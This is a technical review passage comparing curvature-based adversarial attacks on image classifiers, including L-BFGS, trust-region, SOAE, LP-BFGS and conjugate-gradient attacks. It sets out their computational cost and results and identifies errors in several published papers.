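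A longer version of the attack reached 44.00% on the CIFAR-10 network with 3,000 back-propagations per surviving image. The strongest earlier attack, which aimed at each wrong class in turn, needed 180,000 to reach 44.03%. Tashiro and colleagues also improved the PGD step-size schedule, which accounts for part of this saving.

These results don't show that ODI would beat a curvature-based start in a five-gradient attack, because the CIFAR-10 comparison used up to 400 back-propagations per image and ODI depends on having several restarts. Tashiro and colleagues found that the first ODI run was sometimes worse than a run from a random start, because a random set of weights can lead the attack into a poor local maximum. With more restarts, at least one set of weights is likely to be useful. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also describes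 ODI and its variants as methods that assume several restarts. Lee and Chandrakasan's five-gradient test doesn't show whether Eigen or BFGS starts would help over 20 restarts. A direct comparison would run all three on the same network, with two gradients for the start and the same number of PGD steps.

Liu and colleagues try fewer poor weights by learning from images on which the attack has already succeeded. Their adaptive direction initialisation first runs ODI with random weights and keeps the weights that led to adversarial examples. It adds up these weights for each class and uses the signs of the totals to guide two of the weights in later starts, while the others remain random. This guidance needs no additional gradients because it reuses the results of earlier attacks.

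The Eigen start and ODI are more closely related than they look. Let a = Jd again be the rates at which the class scores change along the random direction d. Within one linear piece of a ReLU network, the formula H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J then gives

Hd = Jᵀw, with wₖ = pₖ(aₖ − Σ pₘaₘ).

This is the gradient of a weighted sum of class scores, the same kind of direction that ODI follows. Only the weights differ: ODI draws them at random for all classes, while the Hessian gives almost no weight to classes with almost no probability. For example, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rates of 1, 0 and −1, the Hessian's weights are 0.30, −0.15 and −0.15. On ImageNet, where most of the 1,000 classes are implausible for a given photograph, most of ODI's weights fall on classes that the attack is unlikely to reach.

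The formula could also reduce the computation needed for an Eigen start. Forward passes at x and x + δd give the probabilities and the rates a, and a single back-propagation of the weighted sum at x then gives Hd. This replaces one of the two back-propagations with a forward pass, but it misses the gradient jumps between linear pieces that a finite difference can capture. It would leave four steps for PGD instead of three in a budget of five back-propagations.

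## Using a curvature model at every step

The Eigen and BFGS starts estimate curvature once, at the original image, and the estimate goes out of date as PGD moves away. Several attacks instead build a new curvature model at every step. In the back-propagation count R × (s + T × m), this raises m, the number of gradients per step, to try to lower T, the number of steps. Researchers mostly report T for these attacks, so a tester has to convert their results into back-propagations before comparing them with PGD.

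### The L-BFGS attack

The first attack on deep image classifiers already used a quasi-Newton method. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest perturbation r that makes the network assign an image x to a chosen wrong class l. Solving this problem directly is hard, so they minimised

c‖r‖ + L(x + r, l)

while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. L(x + r, l) is the loss for class l, which is low when the network is confident in l. The constant c sets the penalty on the length of r. The attack has three parts:

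1. Choose a value of c.
2. Minimise the sum with limited-memory BFGS (L-BFGS), which builds its approximate inverse Hessian from the last few steps.
3. Check whether the network now outputs l, adjust c, and minimise again.

The inverse Hessian suits this attack better than it suits PGD + BFGS, because the penalty on length turns the search into an ordinary minimisation.

Descriptions of the search over c can mislead anyone who implements it. Because c multiplies the length, a larger c gives a smaller perturbation, so the attacker wants the largest c that still succeeds. Szegedy and colleagues write that they look for the minimum c, and the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes raising c until the attack succeeds. Both descriptions would be right if c multiplied the loss instead. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) avoids the problem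 by describing the aim as finding the c that gives the closest adversarial example.

The curvature estimate needs no extra gradients, since L-BFGS reuses those it has already computed. The attack takes a lot of computation because it repeats the minimisation for each value of c. If each minimisation takes 30 gradients and the search tries ten values of c, the attack needs 300 back-propagations per image, and an optional bisection mentioned in the review adds more. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that this optimisation made adversarial training impractical at the time.

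On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues used the attack to reduce the accuracy of a small two-layer network to zero, with an average root-mean-square distortion of 0.058 per pixel, or an L2 length of about 1.6. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them were still classified correctly.

### The trust-region attack

A quadratic approximation is accurate only near the point where the attacker computes it. A trust-region method therefore limits each move to a radius within which it relies on the approximation, and adjusts the radius according to how well the last prediction turned out. Yao and colleagues apply this to the difference between two class scores, f = z_y − z_i, where y is the correct class and i is a wrong one. The network errs once f falls below zero. With g and H now standing for the gradient and Hessian of f, the attack works as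 follows:

1. Choose the wrong class i with the smallest value of f/‖g‖, an estimate of the distance to its decision boundary.
2. Find the move d that makes the predicted change, g·d + ½ d·Hd, as low as possible without exceeding the radius.
3. Make the move and divide the actual change in f by the predicted change.
4. If this ratio is above 0.9, multiply the radius by a fixed factor greater than 1. If it is below 0.5, divide the radius by the same factor. Otherwise leave it alone.
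5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network misclassifies the image.

The published pseudocode contains two slips. It subtracts the new value of f from itself, so the ratio is always zero, and it takes a minimum where a maximum is required to enforce the lower bound on the radius. The description in the text is correct.

Yao and colleagues drop the curvature term for ReLU networks. Without it, the attack resembles PGD on the score difference with an automatic step size. Each step needs one back-propagation, and choosing i needs one more for each class score, which adds ten on CIFAR-10. Computing the ratio takes only a forward pass, which the next step needs anyway.

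Even this first-order form reflects curvature. If the straight-line prediction is a fall of 2 and upward curvature reduces that fall by 0.5, the actual fall is 1.5 and the ratio is 0.75. The attacker can use the ratio to decide how far to move, but unlike a Hessian-vector product, it gives no new direction.

Yao and colleagues' best-known result is a speedup of up to 37.5 times over the Carlini-Wagner attack on VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises a weighted sum of perturbation size and a loss based on class scores. On ResNet-50, Yao and colleagues' attack took 1.02 seconds per image and Carlini-Wagner took 27.04. On CIFAR-10, the speedup was at most 14.5 times. The two attacks produced perturbations of similar average size. All these figures are for the first-order form of Yao and colleagues' attack, so they are not evidence that curvature saves computation.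 Yao and colleagues attribute the speedup mainly to avoiding the slow tuning that Carlini-Wagner requires.

### Trust-region steps with curvature

For networks with smooth activations, the second-order form keeps the curvature term and finds each move with the Lanczos algorithm. Lanczos starts from the gradient, scaled to length 1. At each step, it multiplies the latest direction by H, removes the components along the two most recent directions, and scales the result to length 1. After q products, it has q perpendicular directions and a q × q matrix describing the curvature along them. The attack can then find the best move within the radius by solving a problem with q unknowns instead of thousands.

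Lanczos handles the limit on step size correctly because it searches for the lowest predicted value inside the radius. It also handles downward curvature, which would make a quadratic model decrease without bound if the step size were unlimited. But each step requires one gradient and q Hessian-vector products, which together take at least 1 + q back-propagations.

Yao and colleagues compared the two forms on two CIFAR-10 networks with Swish activations, a fully connected one and a version of AlexNet. They fixed the radius at 1 for both. The table shows the percentage robust accuracy after each number of steps.

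| Network and attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, first order | 47.63 | 33.70 | 22.24 | 13.76 | 8.13 | 0.27 |
| Fully connected, second order | 47.84 | 33.37 | 21.49 | 13.30 | 7.39 | 0.20 |
| AlexNet, first order | 51.51 | 28.17 | 12.45 | 5.53 | 2.61 | 0.46 |
| AlexNet, second order | 50.96 | 26.97 | 10.73 | 4.11 | 1.79 | 0.44 |

For the same number of steps, using curvature strengthens the attack in every case except the first step on the fully connected network. But on both networks, for second-order attacks of one to nine steps, a first-order attack with one more step is always stronger. On AlexNet, for example, three second-order steps leave 10.73% accuracy, while four first-order steps leave 5.53%. Even one Hessian-vector product per step doubles the number of back-propagations, so three second-order steps need at least six. With six back-propagations,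 a first-order attack can take six steps, which reduces AlexNet's accuracy to 1.33%.

Fixing the radius may make curvature look less useful than it is. The curvature term grows with the square of the move's length, so an attack with a second-order model might be able to make longer, and therefore fewer, moves than one with a linear model. This experiment couldn't test that because both attacks had to move the same distance.

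Yao and colleagues warn that back-propagating through the Hessian is "very expensive for DNNs" and could limit the second-order attack's usefulness. They leave a solver that needs less computation to future work.

An attack can avoid Hessian-vector products by approximating the Hessian from first derivatives alone. *TEAM* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does this with the Gauss-Newton method, which replaces the Hessian with JᵀJ, where J holds the gradients of the chosen outputs. This takes one back-propagation per chosen output. If J has only one row, JᵀJ has curvature only along that gradient. On CIFAR-10, *TEAM* reports a success rate 0.8% higher than Carlini-Wagner's, with an average L2 perturbation length of 0.70 instead of 0.75.

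### SOAE and its hidden gradients

The most ambitious claims for curvature concern SOAE (second-order adversarial examples), the Krylov attack that Qian and colleagues proposed in 2022. They report that it needs fewer than four iterations, while PGD needs 7 or 20. The journal paper *Developing Hessian–Free Second–Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Training* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents the same attack and the same accuracy tables, and adds a remark on running time.

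At each iteration, SOAE moves the image along H⁻¹g, where g and H are again the gradient and Hessian of the loss. It never computes the inverse. Instead it looks for a δ that satisfies Hδ = g, using GMRES (the generalised minimal residual method):

1. Compute g at the current image and take δ = g as a first guess.
2. Compute Hg by a finite difference. The residual g − Hg measures how far the guess is from a solution. Scale it to length 1 to get the first basis vector.
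3. Multiply the latest basis vector by H with another finite difference, remove the components along all earlier basis vectors, and scale the result to length 1.
4. Find the combination of basis vectors that makes the residual shortest when added to the guess. This is a least-squares problem with one unknown per basis vector.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the residual has shrunk to a fraction τ of its first length. Then move the image along the solution and clip the result to the perturbation limit.

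The basis vectors span a Krylov subspace, and computing each one takes a Hessian-vector product. If GMRES stops after q products, the iteration needs q + 2 back-propagations: one for g, one for Hg and q for the basis. Qian and colleagues also count one forward and one backward pass per product in their analysis of running time.

They recommend a τ between 0.0001 and 0.001. The table shows the number of back-propagations for four iterations, calculated from the values of q they report.

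| Tolerance τ | q, CIFAR-10 | Four iterations, CIFAR-10 | q, ImageNet | Four iterations, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 96 | 221 | 892 |
| 0.01 | 38 | 160 | 327 | 1,316 |
| 0.001 | 65 | 268 | 746 | 2,992 |
| 0.0001 | 117 | 476 | 1,324 | 5,304 |

At τ = 0.001, four iterations of SOAE on a CIFAR-10 image take about 13 times as many back-propagations as PGD-20, so a fair baseline there would be something like 13 restarts of PGD-20. On ImageNet, four iterations take more back-propagations than AutoAttack uses on an image when all four of its attacks fail.

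The papers also give lower and higher values for q. The text states that 15 is enough for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and cites the hyperparameter analysis, but the smallest value in that analysis is 17 for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-10, both at τ = 0.1. Elsewhere, Qian and colleagues write that q can be one twentieth of the number of inputs, which would be about 154 for CIFAR-10. Even with q at 15, four iterations would take 68 back-propagations, more than three times as many as PGD-20.

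The running times support the same conclusion. Qian and colleagues concede in the journal version that iterations cannot fully measure computation, but say an SOAE iteration takes only a little longer than a first-order one. Yet generating SOAE examples for all of CIFAR-10 took an hour longer than AutoAttack on the same graphics card. Four SOAE iterations on 10,000 images should take about 2.7 million back-propagations, while AutoAttack would need about 7.7 million for the surviving images alone on the PGD-trained ResNet-18 in their tables. Either the timed SOAE attack used many more gradients than four iterations would need, or the computation outside the network was slow.

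SOAE also needs extra memory because GMRES has to keep every basis vector, although Qian and colleagues claim that it needs no extra storage. The vectors take only 0.8 megabytes per CIFAR-10 image with q at 65, but about 450 megabytes per ImageNet image with q at 746, or 57 gigabytes for a batch of 128. Qian and colleagues chose GMRES because they believed the Hessian was not symmetric, but the Hessian of a smooth loss always is. MINRES, a related method for symmetric matrices, would need the same number of products and store only a few vectors.

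### Where the inverse Hessian leads

The derivation of SOAE begins by setting the derivative of the quadratic approximation to zero:

g + Hδ = 0, so δ = −H⁻¹g.

Qian and colleagues leave out the minus sign and use H⁻¹g, and this mistake is probably why the attack works. Cross-entropy is convex within a linear piece of a ReLU network, so the stationary point −H⁻¹g is the minimum of the quadratic approximation. Moving there would make the network more confident in the right answer. Reversing the sign makes the attack increase the loss, though it no longer moves towards a stationary point.

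The two-pixel loss used to compare the Eigen and BFGS starts has gradient (1, 0.1) and second derivatives 0.2 and 10. Its stationary point is at (−5, −0.01), ten times farther than the limit of 0.5 allows, and the loss there is 2.5 lower than at the image. Moving the opposite way, along H⁻¹g, as far as the limit raises the loss by 0.53, while the best perturbation within the limit raises it by 1.35.

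Even with the right sign, a stationary point would be the wrong target, because the best perturbation usually lies on the edge of the allowed region. The trust-region attack searches for the best point within its radius, whereas SOAE solves an equation that does not include the limit, then clips the solution.

For a ReLU network, we can work out exactly what the equation Hδ = g asks for. Let a = Jδ be the changes in the class scores, and use the earlier formulas for a linear piece, g = Jᵀ(p − e) and H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J. The equation holds if

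a = −1/p_y for the correct class y, and 0 for every wrong class,

because multiplying this a by diag(p) − ppᵀ gives p − e. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, so the solution makes every wrong class gain 1/p_y on the correct one. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01, the class at 0.01 gains as much as the class at 0.39. An attacker needs only one wrong class to win, so part of the perturbation is wasted on a class that has little chance.

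The same formula gives a reason to doubt the large values of q. With ten classes, the Hessian inside a linear piece has rank at most 9, so GMRES should solve the equation exactly in at most nine products. Qian and colleagues report between 22 and 243 on CIFAR-10. The extra products must come from rounding errors or from gradient jumps between linear pieces. Rounding is more likely, because they recommend a difference step of at most 10⁻⁵. A step of that size along a random unit vector produces an error several times larger than the product itself, by the rough figures given earlier. If rounding is the cause, much of the computation goes into fitting noise.

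Qian and colleagues also claim to prove that SOAE is better than PGD. Their proof bounds the gap between SOAE's loss and the highest possible loss, but it assumes only that both perturbations are within the limit. The same bound therefore applies to PGD, to random noise within the limit and to an unperturbed input.

### SOAE's results

Despite these problems, SOAE does well in tests by its inventors. The table shows clean and robust accuracy for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. SOAR, STN and SCORPIO are earlier training methods that use second-order information, and SOAT is adversarial training with SOAE examples.

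| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | SOAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.54% | 0.14% | 0.05% | 0.08% |
| PGD | 80.64% | 42.86% | 40.59% | 38.19% |
| TRADES | 85.61% | 45.38% | 41.34% | 40.26% |
| SOAR | 87.95% | 56.06% | 19.66% | 35.45% |
| STN | 83.03% | 52.34% | 38.00% | 37.98% |
| SCORPIO | 86.58% | 49.56% | 39.27% | 38.75% |
| SOAT | 85.47% | 54.72% | 45.98% | 49.27% |

SOAE beats AutoAttack on four of the seven networks, by 0.02 to 2.40 points. AutoAttack is stronger on the standard, SOAT and SOAR networks, though Qian and colleagues name only the SOAR network as an exception to SOAE's lead. Their WideResNet results follow the same pattern. On 100 ImageNet classes, SOAE is stronger on all four adversarially trained networks, by up to 8.35 points.

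The SOAR row suggests gradient masking. FGSM leaves 55.70% of images correctly classified, slightly fewer than PGD-20 does, although twenty steps should work better than one. SOAE fools the model on many more images than PGD does, but AutoAttack shows that SOAE still misses adversarial examples for at least 15 of every 100 images.

The MNIST results look more impressive, but they are weak evidence about the attack because the network is unusually poor. The network is a PGD-trained ResNet-18, and its accuracy is 30.85% under SOAE and 49.10% under AutoAttack. It classifies only 86.34% of clean digits correctly, fewer than a linear classifier that Szegedy and colleagues trained in 2013 (92.6%). Its accuracy also falls to 55.89% under PGD-20 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* reports 92.5% for another PGD-trained digit classifier under a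 limit nearly ten times as large.

Other figures are also inconsistent. In the experiment on τ, Qian and colleagues count accuracy below 16% on a standard ResNet-18 as good performance, but their main table gives 0.08% for the same kind of network. The difference may come from the number of iterations. Their distortion figures are puzzling too. FGSM at 8/255 should have a peak signal-to-noise ratio (a logarithmic measure on which less distortion scores higher) of about 30 decibels. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1 but the formula uses a maximum of 255, the ratio should be at least 78. They report 74.70, which with that mismatch would mean a typical change of about 12/255, above the 8/255 limit.

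These inconsistencies make independent replication important, especially as the preprint and the journal article report the same results and so are not separate evidence. Replication would be fairly easy, because anyone with the saved images and the network could check that each perturbation is within 8/255 and that the network gets each image wrong.

The case for SOAE in adversarial training is mixed. The SOAT network keeps 45.98% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 40.59% for the PGD-trained one, which is a large gain if it holds up. But at 268 back-propagations per image, training on 50,000 images for 300 epochs would take about 4 billion back-propagations for the attack alone, while PGD-7 takes 105 million.

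### LP-BFGS

An attack can keep the Hessian small by changing only a small fraction of the pixel values. In *LP-BFGS Attack*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022) rank the values by integrated gradients, a score based on the average gradient along a path from a baseline image to the real one, then run ordinary BFGS on the top-ranked values and leave the rest unchanged. The approximate inverse Hessian takes up 4 megabytes for 1,000 values, but would take up about 155 gigabytes for all 196,608 values of a 256 × 256 colour image.

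The ranking needs a gradient at each point sampled along the path. BFGS then runs for 200 iterations with a line search that checks slopes as well as losses, so each trial step needs a back-propagation. The total is therefore at least 200 back-propagations per image, plus those for the ranking.

Zhang and colleagues compared LP-BFGS with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses Adam, a first-order optimiser. Both attacks ran on the same selected values for 200 iterations. The table gives success rates on a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet.

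| Attack | 20 values | 100 values | 400 values | 1,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP-BFGS, Carlini-Wagner loss | 14.58% | 44.55% | 76.26% | 83.87% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 14.10% | 47.93% | 85.06% | 96.17% |
| LP-BFGS, cross-entropy | 15.06% | 52.23% | 89.31% | 97.60% |

With cross-entropy, LP-BFGS performs better. But when both attacks use the same loss, BFGS is slightly better at 20 values and clearly worse from 100 onwards. This suggests that the advantage comes from the choice of loss rather than the curvature model. BFGS would also be expected to do worse as the number of values grows, since 200 iterations provide few measurements for estimating a matrix of a million entries.

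Cross-entropy also produces much larger changes, with an average L2 length of 12.75 at 1,000 values, compared with 1.86 for Carlini-Wagner. LP-BFGS took about four times as long, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness.

### Averaging gradients over noise

*On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* describes an attack that replaces the gradient at each PGD step with the average gradient over noisy copies of the image. Like PGD + Eigen, it looks for the top eigenvector of the Hessian H, which is the best direction when the gradient g at x is zero. For a random direction d and a small step ξ, the gradient at x + ξd is then approximately ξHd, so one round of power iteration needs only one gradient.

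The attack then averages the gradient over many draws of d to reduce the randomness, but this removes the curvature it was meant to find. Positive and negative draws are equally likely, so Hd averages to zero, and on a quadratic loss the averaged gradient is g. In general, the average is the gradient of a smoothed version of the loss, which can still be useful when the original loss is nearly flat around the image or has misleading local detail.

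The experiments fit this explanation. The networks below were trained on MNIST against L-infinity attacks, then attacked with an L2 limit of 4.

| Training | PGD | Noise-averaged attack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 92.8% | 0.0% |
| TRADES | 91.7% | 3.2% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 65.3% | 65.8% |
| Domain adaptation | 63.6% | 64.0% |

On the first two networks, PGD had missed almost every adversarial example. On the other two, which were trained in ways meant to prevent misleadingly flat losses, averaging made no real difference. When the attack used the L-infinity norm, as training had, it lowered the first network's accuracy only from 92.5% to 91.3%. According to the paper, similar results did not appear on CIFAR-10. This is consistent with Qian and colleagues' tests, in which a closely related attack lowered the accuracy of their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 to 40.32%, only 2.5 points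 lower than PGD-20 did.

A 40-step attack with ten noisy copies per step takes 400 back-propagations, so it doesn't save computation, though it is a reasonable check for gradient masking.

### The costs side by side

The table converts each attack's iterations into back-propagations per image. The tests differ in network, norm and limit, so accuracies are comparable only between rows with the same test. The totals for L-BFGS and the noise-averaged attack use the illustrative settings above. The trust-region totals exclude back-propagations used to choose the class, and the SOAE total assumes four iterations at τ = 0.001. For LP-BFGS, the last column gives the share of images on which the attack failed.

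| Attack | Test | Gradients per iteration | Total back-propagations | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | Small MNIST network, no fixed limit | 1 or more | 300 | 0% |
| Trust region, first order | AlexNet with Swish, ten steps | 1 | 10 | 0.46% |
| Trust region, second order | AlexNet with Swish, ten steps | 2 or more | 20 or more | 0.44% |
| PGD-20 | PGD-trained ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 20 | 42.86% |
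| SOAE | PGD-trained ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 67 | 268 | 38.19% |
| AutoAttack | PGD-trained ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1 in its gradient attacks | up to 1,900 | 40.59% |
| LP-BFGS, 1,000 values | ResNet-34, ImageNet | 1 or more | 200 or more, plus ranking | 2.4% |
| Noise-averaged | PGD-trained MNIST network, L2 limit 4 | 10 | 400 | 0.0% |

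## Getting curvature from gradients already computed

PGD uses each gradient for one step and then discards it. Keeping the previous gradient allows an attack to measure curvature without extra back-propagations, because the difference between two successive gradients is approximately the Hessian H multiplied by the move between them. This measures curvature only along the direction of the last move. Adversarial training can provide another gradient without an extra back-propagation, since the backward pass that updates the weights can also return a gradient for the attacked image.

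### The conjugate gradient direction

Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG), the attack that Yamamura and colleagues propose, adapts a classical method for solving linear equations and optimising smooth functions. Let gₜ be the gradient after t steps, sₜ₋₁ the direction of the previous step, and Δ = gₜ − gₜ₋₁ the change in the gradient. ACG moves along

sₜ = gₜ + β sₜ₋₁,

where the number β is chosen so that the new step preserves what the last one achieved. Let m be the last move. The slope of the loss along m is g·m, and a small move along sₜ changes that slope in proportion to m·Hsₜ. Because H is symmetric, this equals sₜ·Hm, which is approximately sₜ·Δ. The slope along m therefore stays the same if sₜ·Δ = 0, and solving for β gives

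β = −(gₜ·Δ)/(sₜ₋₁·Δ).

All the curvature information enters through Δ. The attack needs two stored vectors and two dot products to use it, and no further gradients.

For example, suppose a perturbation (d₁, d₂) of two pixels raises the loss by d₁ + d₂ − ½d₁² − 5d₂², which is highest at (1, 0.1). The first step follows the gradient (1, 1) and, with the best step length, reaches (0.182, 0.182). The gradient there is (0.818, −0.818), so Δ is (−0.182, −1.818) and β is 0.669. The new direction, (1.488, −0.149), points straight at the maximum, and the second step reaches it. Steps along the gradient, even with the best length, would each close only about a third of the remaining gap in loss.

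In L-infinity, ACG turns the direction into a step as PGD does:

xₜ₊₁ = P(xₜ + η · sign(sₜ)).

The step size η follows APGD's schedule, starting at 2ε. When the schedule reduces η, ACG returns to the best point so far and restores the direction saved at that point. If the denominator of β is zero, ACG sets β to zero and takes an ordinary gradient step.

The classical method is guaranteed to find the maximum of a quadratic that bends downwards in every direction in at most as many steps as there are inputs, provided each step has the best length. An attack meets none of these conditions. The Hessian changes along the way, so a new direction preserves the result of the last move but not of earlier ones. Inside a linear piece of a ReLU network, cross-entropy never bends downwards, and the best perturbation usually lies on the edge of the allowed region. Taking signs and clipping also break the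 condition sₜ·Δ = 0, since sign(sₜ)·Δ is generally nonzero. The slope along sₜ is ‖gₜ‖² + β sₜ₋₁·gₜ. The best step length would make the second term zero, but with a preset step size it can be negative and large enough for sₜ to point downhill. Even if the guarantee held, the maximum could take up to 3,072 steps to find for a CIFAR-10 image, more than the 1,900 back-propagations that AutoAttack uses.

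### ACG against APGD

Yamamura and colleagues compared ACG with APGD on 64 defended networks from RobustBench (42 for CIFAR-10, 17 for CIFAR-100 and 5 for ImageNet). Both attacks took 100 steps per run and maximised the difference between the highest wrong-class score and the correct-class score. With five runs each, ACG fooled the network on more images than APGD did for 63 of the 64 networks. The median gain was just under half a percentage point, and the gain exceeded one point on only six networks. With the scaled loss from AutoAttack's targeted APGD, ACG did better on all 64.

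The table gives robust accuracy for five of the networks. The column headings show the maximum number of back-propagations per image. The perturbation limit is 8/255 for both CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Network | APGD, 100 | ACG, 100 | APGD, 500 | ACG, 500 | AutoAttack, 1,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 51.27% | 46.60% | 50.33% | 44.23% | 41.44% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 60.62% | 60.32% | 60.41% | 59.97% | 59.53% |
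| PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 46.45% | 45.58% | 46.18% | 45.10% | 43.93% |
| PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 20.22% | 19.76% | 20.01% | 19.37% | 18.95% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 37.28% | 36.94% | 37.14% | 36.30% | 34.96% |

On about three quarters of the networks, one run of ACG succeeded on at least as many images as five runs of APGD, with one fifth of the maximum number of back-propagations. However, five runs of APGD were only slightly harder to match than one. The four extra runs lowered robust accuracy by less than one percentage point on every network in the table, and by less than 0.3 points on four of them.

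The saving also doesn't extend to short attacks. On WideResNet-28-4, APGD's success rate rose quickly and almost levelled off early in the run, while ACG's was still rising at the end. The other networks showed the same trend. ACG is therefore a good choice for attacks with about 100 back-propagations, but these results give no reason to prefer it for attacks with five or ten.

### Why ACG finds more adversarial examples

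ACG's advantage seems to come from searching more widely, and its step size helps to explain how. Every entry of the perturbation d lies between −ε and ε. If the attack adds or subtracts 2ε and clips the result, the entry always ends at ε or −ε. As long as the step size is 2ε, and ignoring the limits on pixel values, the update therefore reduces to

dₜ₊₁ = ε · sign(sₜ).

Each step jumps to a corner of the allowed region, and the previous position affects the choice of corner only through sₜ. A plain gradient step of this size would jump to ε · sign(gₜ), so the perturbation would not move if the gradient's signs had not changed. The term β sₜ₋₁ can flip some of those signs, and each flip moves a pixel value across the whole allowed range.

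Measurements by Yamamura and colleagues fit this account. ACG moved farther per step than APGD and lost less of its movement to the projection. APGD tended to step outside the allowed region, and the projection returned it to nearly the same place. ACG also scored higher on their Diversity Index, which measures how little the last ten points cluster, especially while the step size was large.

ACG's wider movement let it change its target, the wrong class with the highest score. The target changed at least once on 42.47% of CIFAR-10 images under ACG and on 1.36% under APGD. On 96.14% of the images that only ACG fooled, the two attacks ended with different targets.

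In another experiment, the attack on the WideResNet-28-4 switched between conjugate and gradient directions partway through. Using conjugate directions only while the step size was 2ε gave a robust accuracy of 44.23%, the same as using them throughout. Using them only after the step size had fallen to ε or below gave 49.15%, only slightly below APGD's 50.33%. So the benefit comes from the longest steps, where a quadratic approximation should be least accurate.

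Negative values of β matter too. Convergence proofs for conjugate gradient methods often assume that β is never negative, and many implementations replace negative values with zero. When Yamamura and colleagues did this, between 30% and 41% of the steps became plain gradient steps. Robust accuracy on the WideResNet-28-4 rose from 44.23% to 49.32%, and on two other networks the attack became slightly weaker than APGD. A negative β pushes the attack away from its previous direction. Negative values are common when the loss bends upwards, because Δ then tends to have a positive dot product with both gₜ and sₜ₋₁.

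The curvature information seems to help. Yamamura and colleagues tried seven published formulas for β on the WideResNet-28-4. Three multiply the current gradient by the gradient difference, as the formula above does, and gave robust accuracies of 44.23% to 47.95%. Two that use the gradient's squared length instead gave 51.12% and 51.92%. However, this margin loss is piecewise linear in a ReLU network, so Δ reflects only the gradient's jumps between pieces. ACG uses Δ more as a guide to where to search next than as a precise estimate of curvature.

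A tester who plans to run AutoAttack anyway gains little from ACG. When Yamamura and colleagues replaced the first of AutoAttack's four attacks with ACG and tested the result on eight networks, the success rate changed by at most 0.32 points and fell slightly on two of them. AutoAttack already targets nine wrong classes in turn, so it probably finds most of the images that ACG gains by changing target. A 2024 follow-up, *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, pursues more varied search.

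### Predicting gradients from the clean image

A training attack can afford to be less thorough than a test, because it only has to produce useful examples. Gong (2023), in *Reducing Adversarial Training Cost with Gradient Approximation*, computes one gradient g at the clean image x and predicts the others from it. For a perturbation δ, the prediction is

g(x + δ) ≈ g + Hδ.

This holds if H barely changes between x and x + δ, since the error comes from third derivatives and grows with the square of δ's length. In a ReLU network, the perturbation must also not cross too many boundaries between linear pieces. Gong checked the corresponding quadratic approximation of the loss during adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and its average error fell over time to 0.0008 for a ResNet-18 and 0.0005 for a ResNet-50. But a small error in the loss doesn't show that the predicted gradients have the right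 signs, and the attack uses only the signs.

The difficulty is in obtaining H. Gong borrows from the Gauss-Newton method and replaces H with ggᵀ, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is gᵢgⱼ. Multiplying this by δ gives (g·δ)g, so the predicted gradient is

g + (g·δ)g = (1 + g·δ)g.

Every predicted gradient is a multiple of the first one, so its signs stay the same at every step as long as 1 + g·δ is positive. This nearly always holds when gradients are short. A random start within 8/255 typically gives a g·δ of about 0.02 times the gradient's length, and each step then increases g·δ.

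If the code follows the published formulas, the ten steps are therefore equivalent to one. Gong uses steps of 1/255 and a limit of 8/255, so the attack moves each pixel value by 10/255 in the direction of the clean gradient's sign and clips the result. This is almost the same as fast adversarial training, a method from 2020. *SORA* describes that method as a single FGSM step from a random start, with a recommended step size of 10/255. The only difference is that fast adversarial training computes the gradient at the random start.

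The approximation has some justification, because with two classes the exact Hessian within a linear piece is a multiple of ggᵀ. But that curvature lies along the gradient, so it can't change the attack's direction. More generally, a gradient at a single point doesn't show how the gradient changes elsewhere. Gong also suggests keeping only the diagonal of H, which could change the signs, but computing the diagonal exactly generally takes about one Hessian-vector product per input.

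The table shows the training times on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with robust accuracy under PGD.

| Network | Ordinary training | PGD-10 training | Gong's method | Robust accuracy, PGD-10 training | Robust accuracy, Gong's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 31 min | 421 min | 226 min | 46.64% | 45.50% |
| ResNet-18 | 17 min | 189 min | 132 min | 42.10% | 41.39% |
| ResNet-50 | 41 min | 563 min | 277 min | 46.26% | 44.54% |
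| WideResNet-28-4 | 94 min | 1,345 min | 537 min | 47.07% | 46.27% |

The method saves 30% to 60% of the training time and loses 0.7 to 1.7 points of robust accuracy. Accuracy on clean images rises by 1.2 to 3.0 points, which is typical of training on a weaker attack. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy for ResNet-18 falls from 11.55% to 9.90%, a larger relative loss. On ResNet-50, stopping early cut the training time of Gong's method to 167 minutes and raised its robust accuracy to 45.23%, while PGD-10 training with early stopping took 479 minutes and reached 46.33%.

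The saving should be larger. With one back-propagation for the attack and one for the weights, training should take about twice as long as ordinary training, but in the table it takes six to eight times as long. This is probably because the code builds the full matrix ggᵀ for every image and multiplies by it at each of the ten steps, although a single sign step would give the same perturbation. Gong's timings for individual steps are hard to interpret because they range from 5 to 31 milliseconds depending on the network, even though these steps don't use the network.

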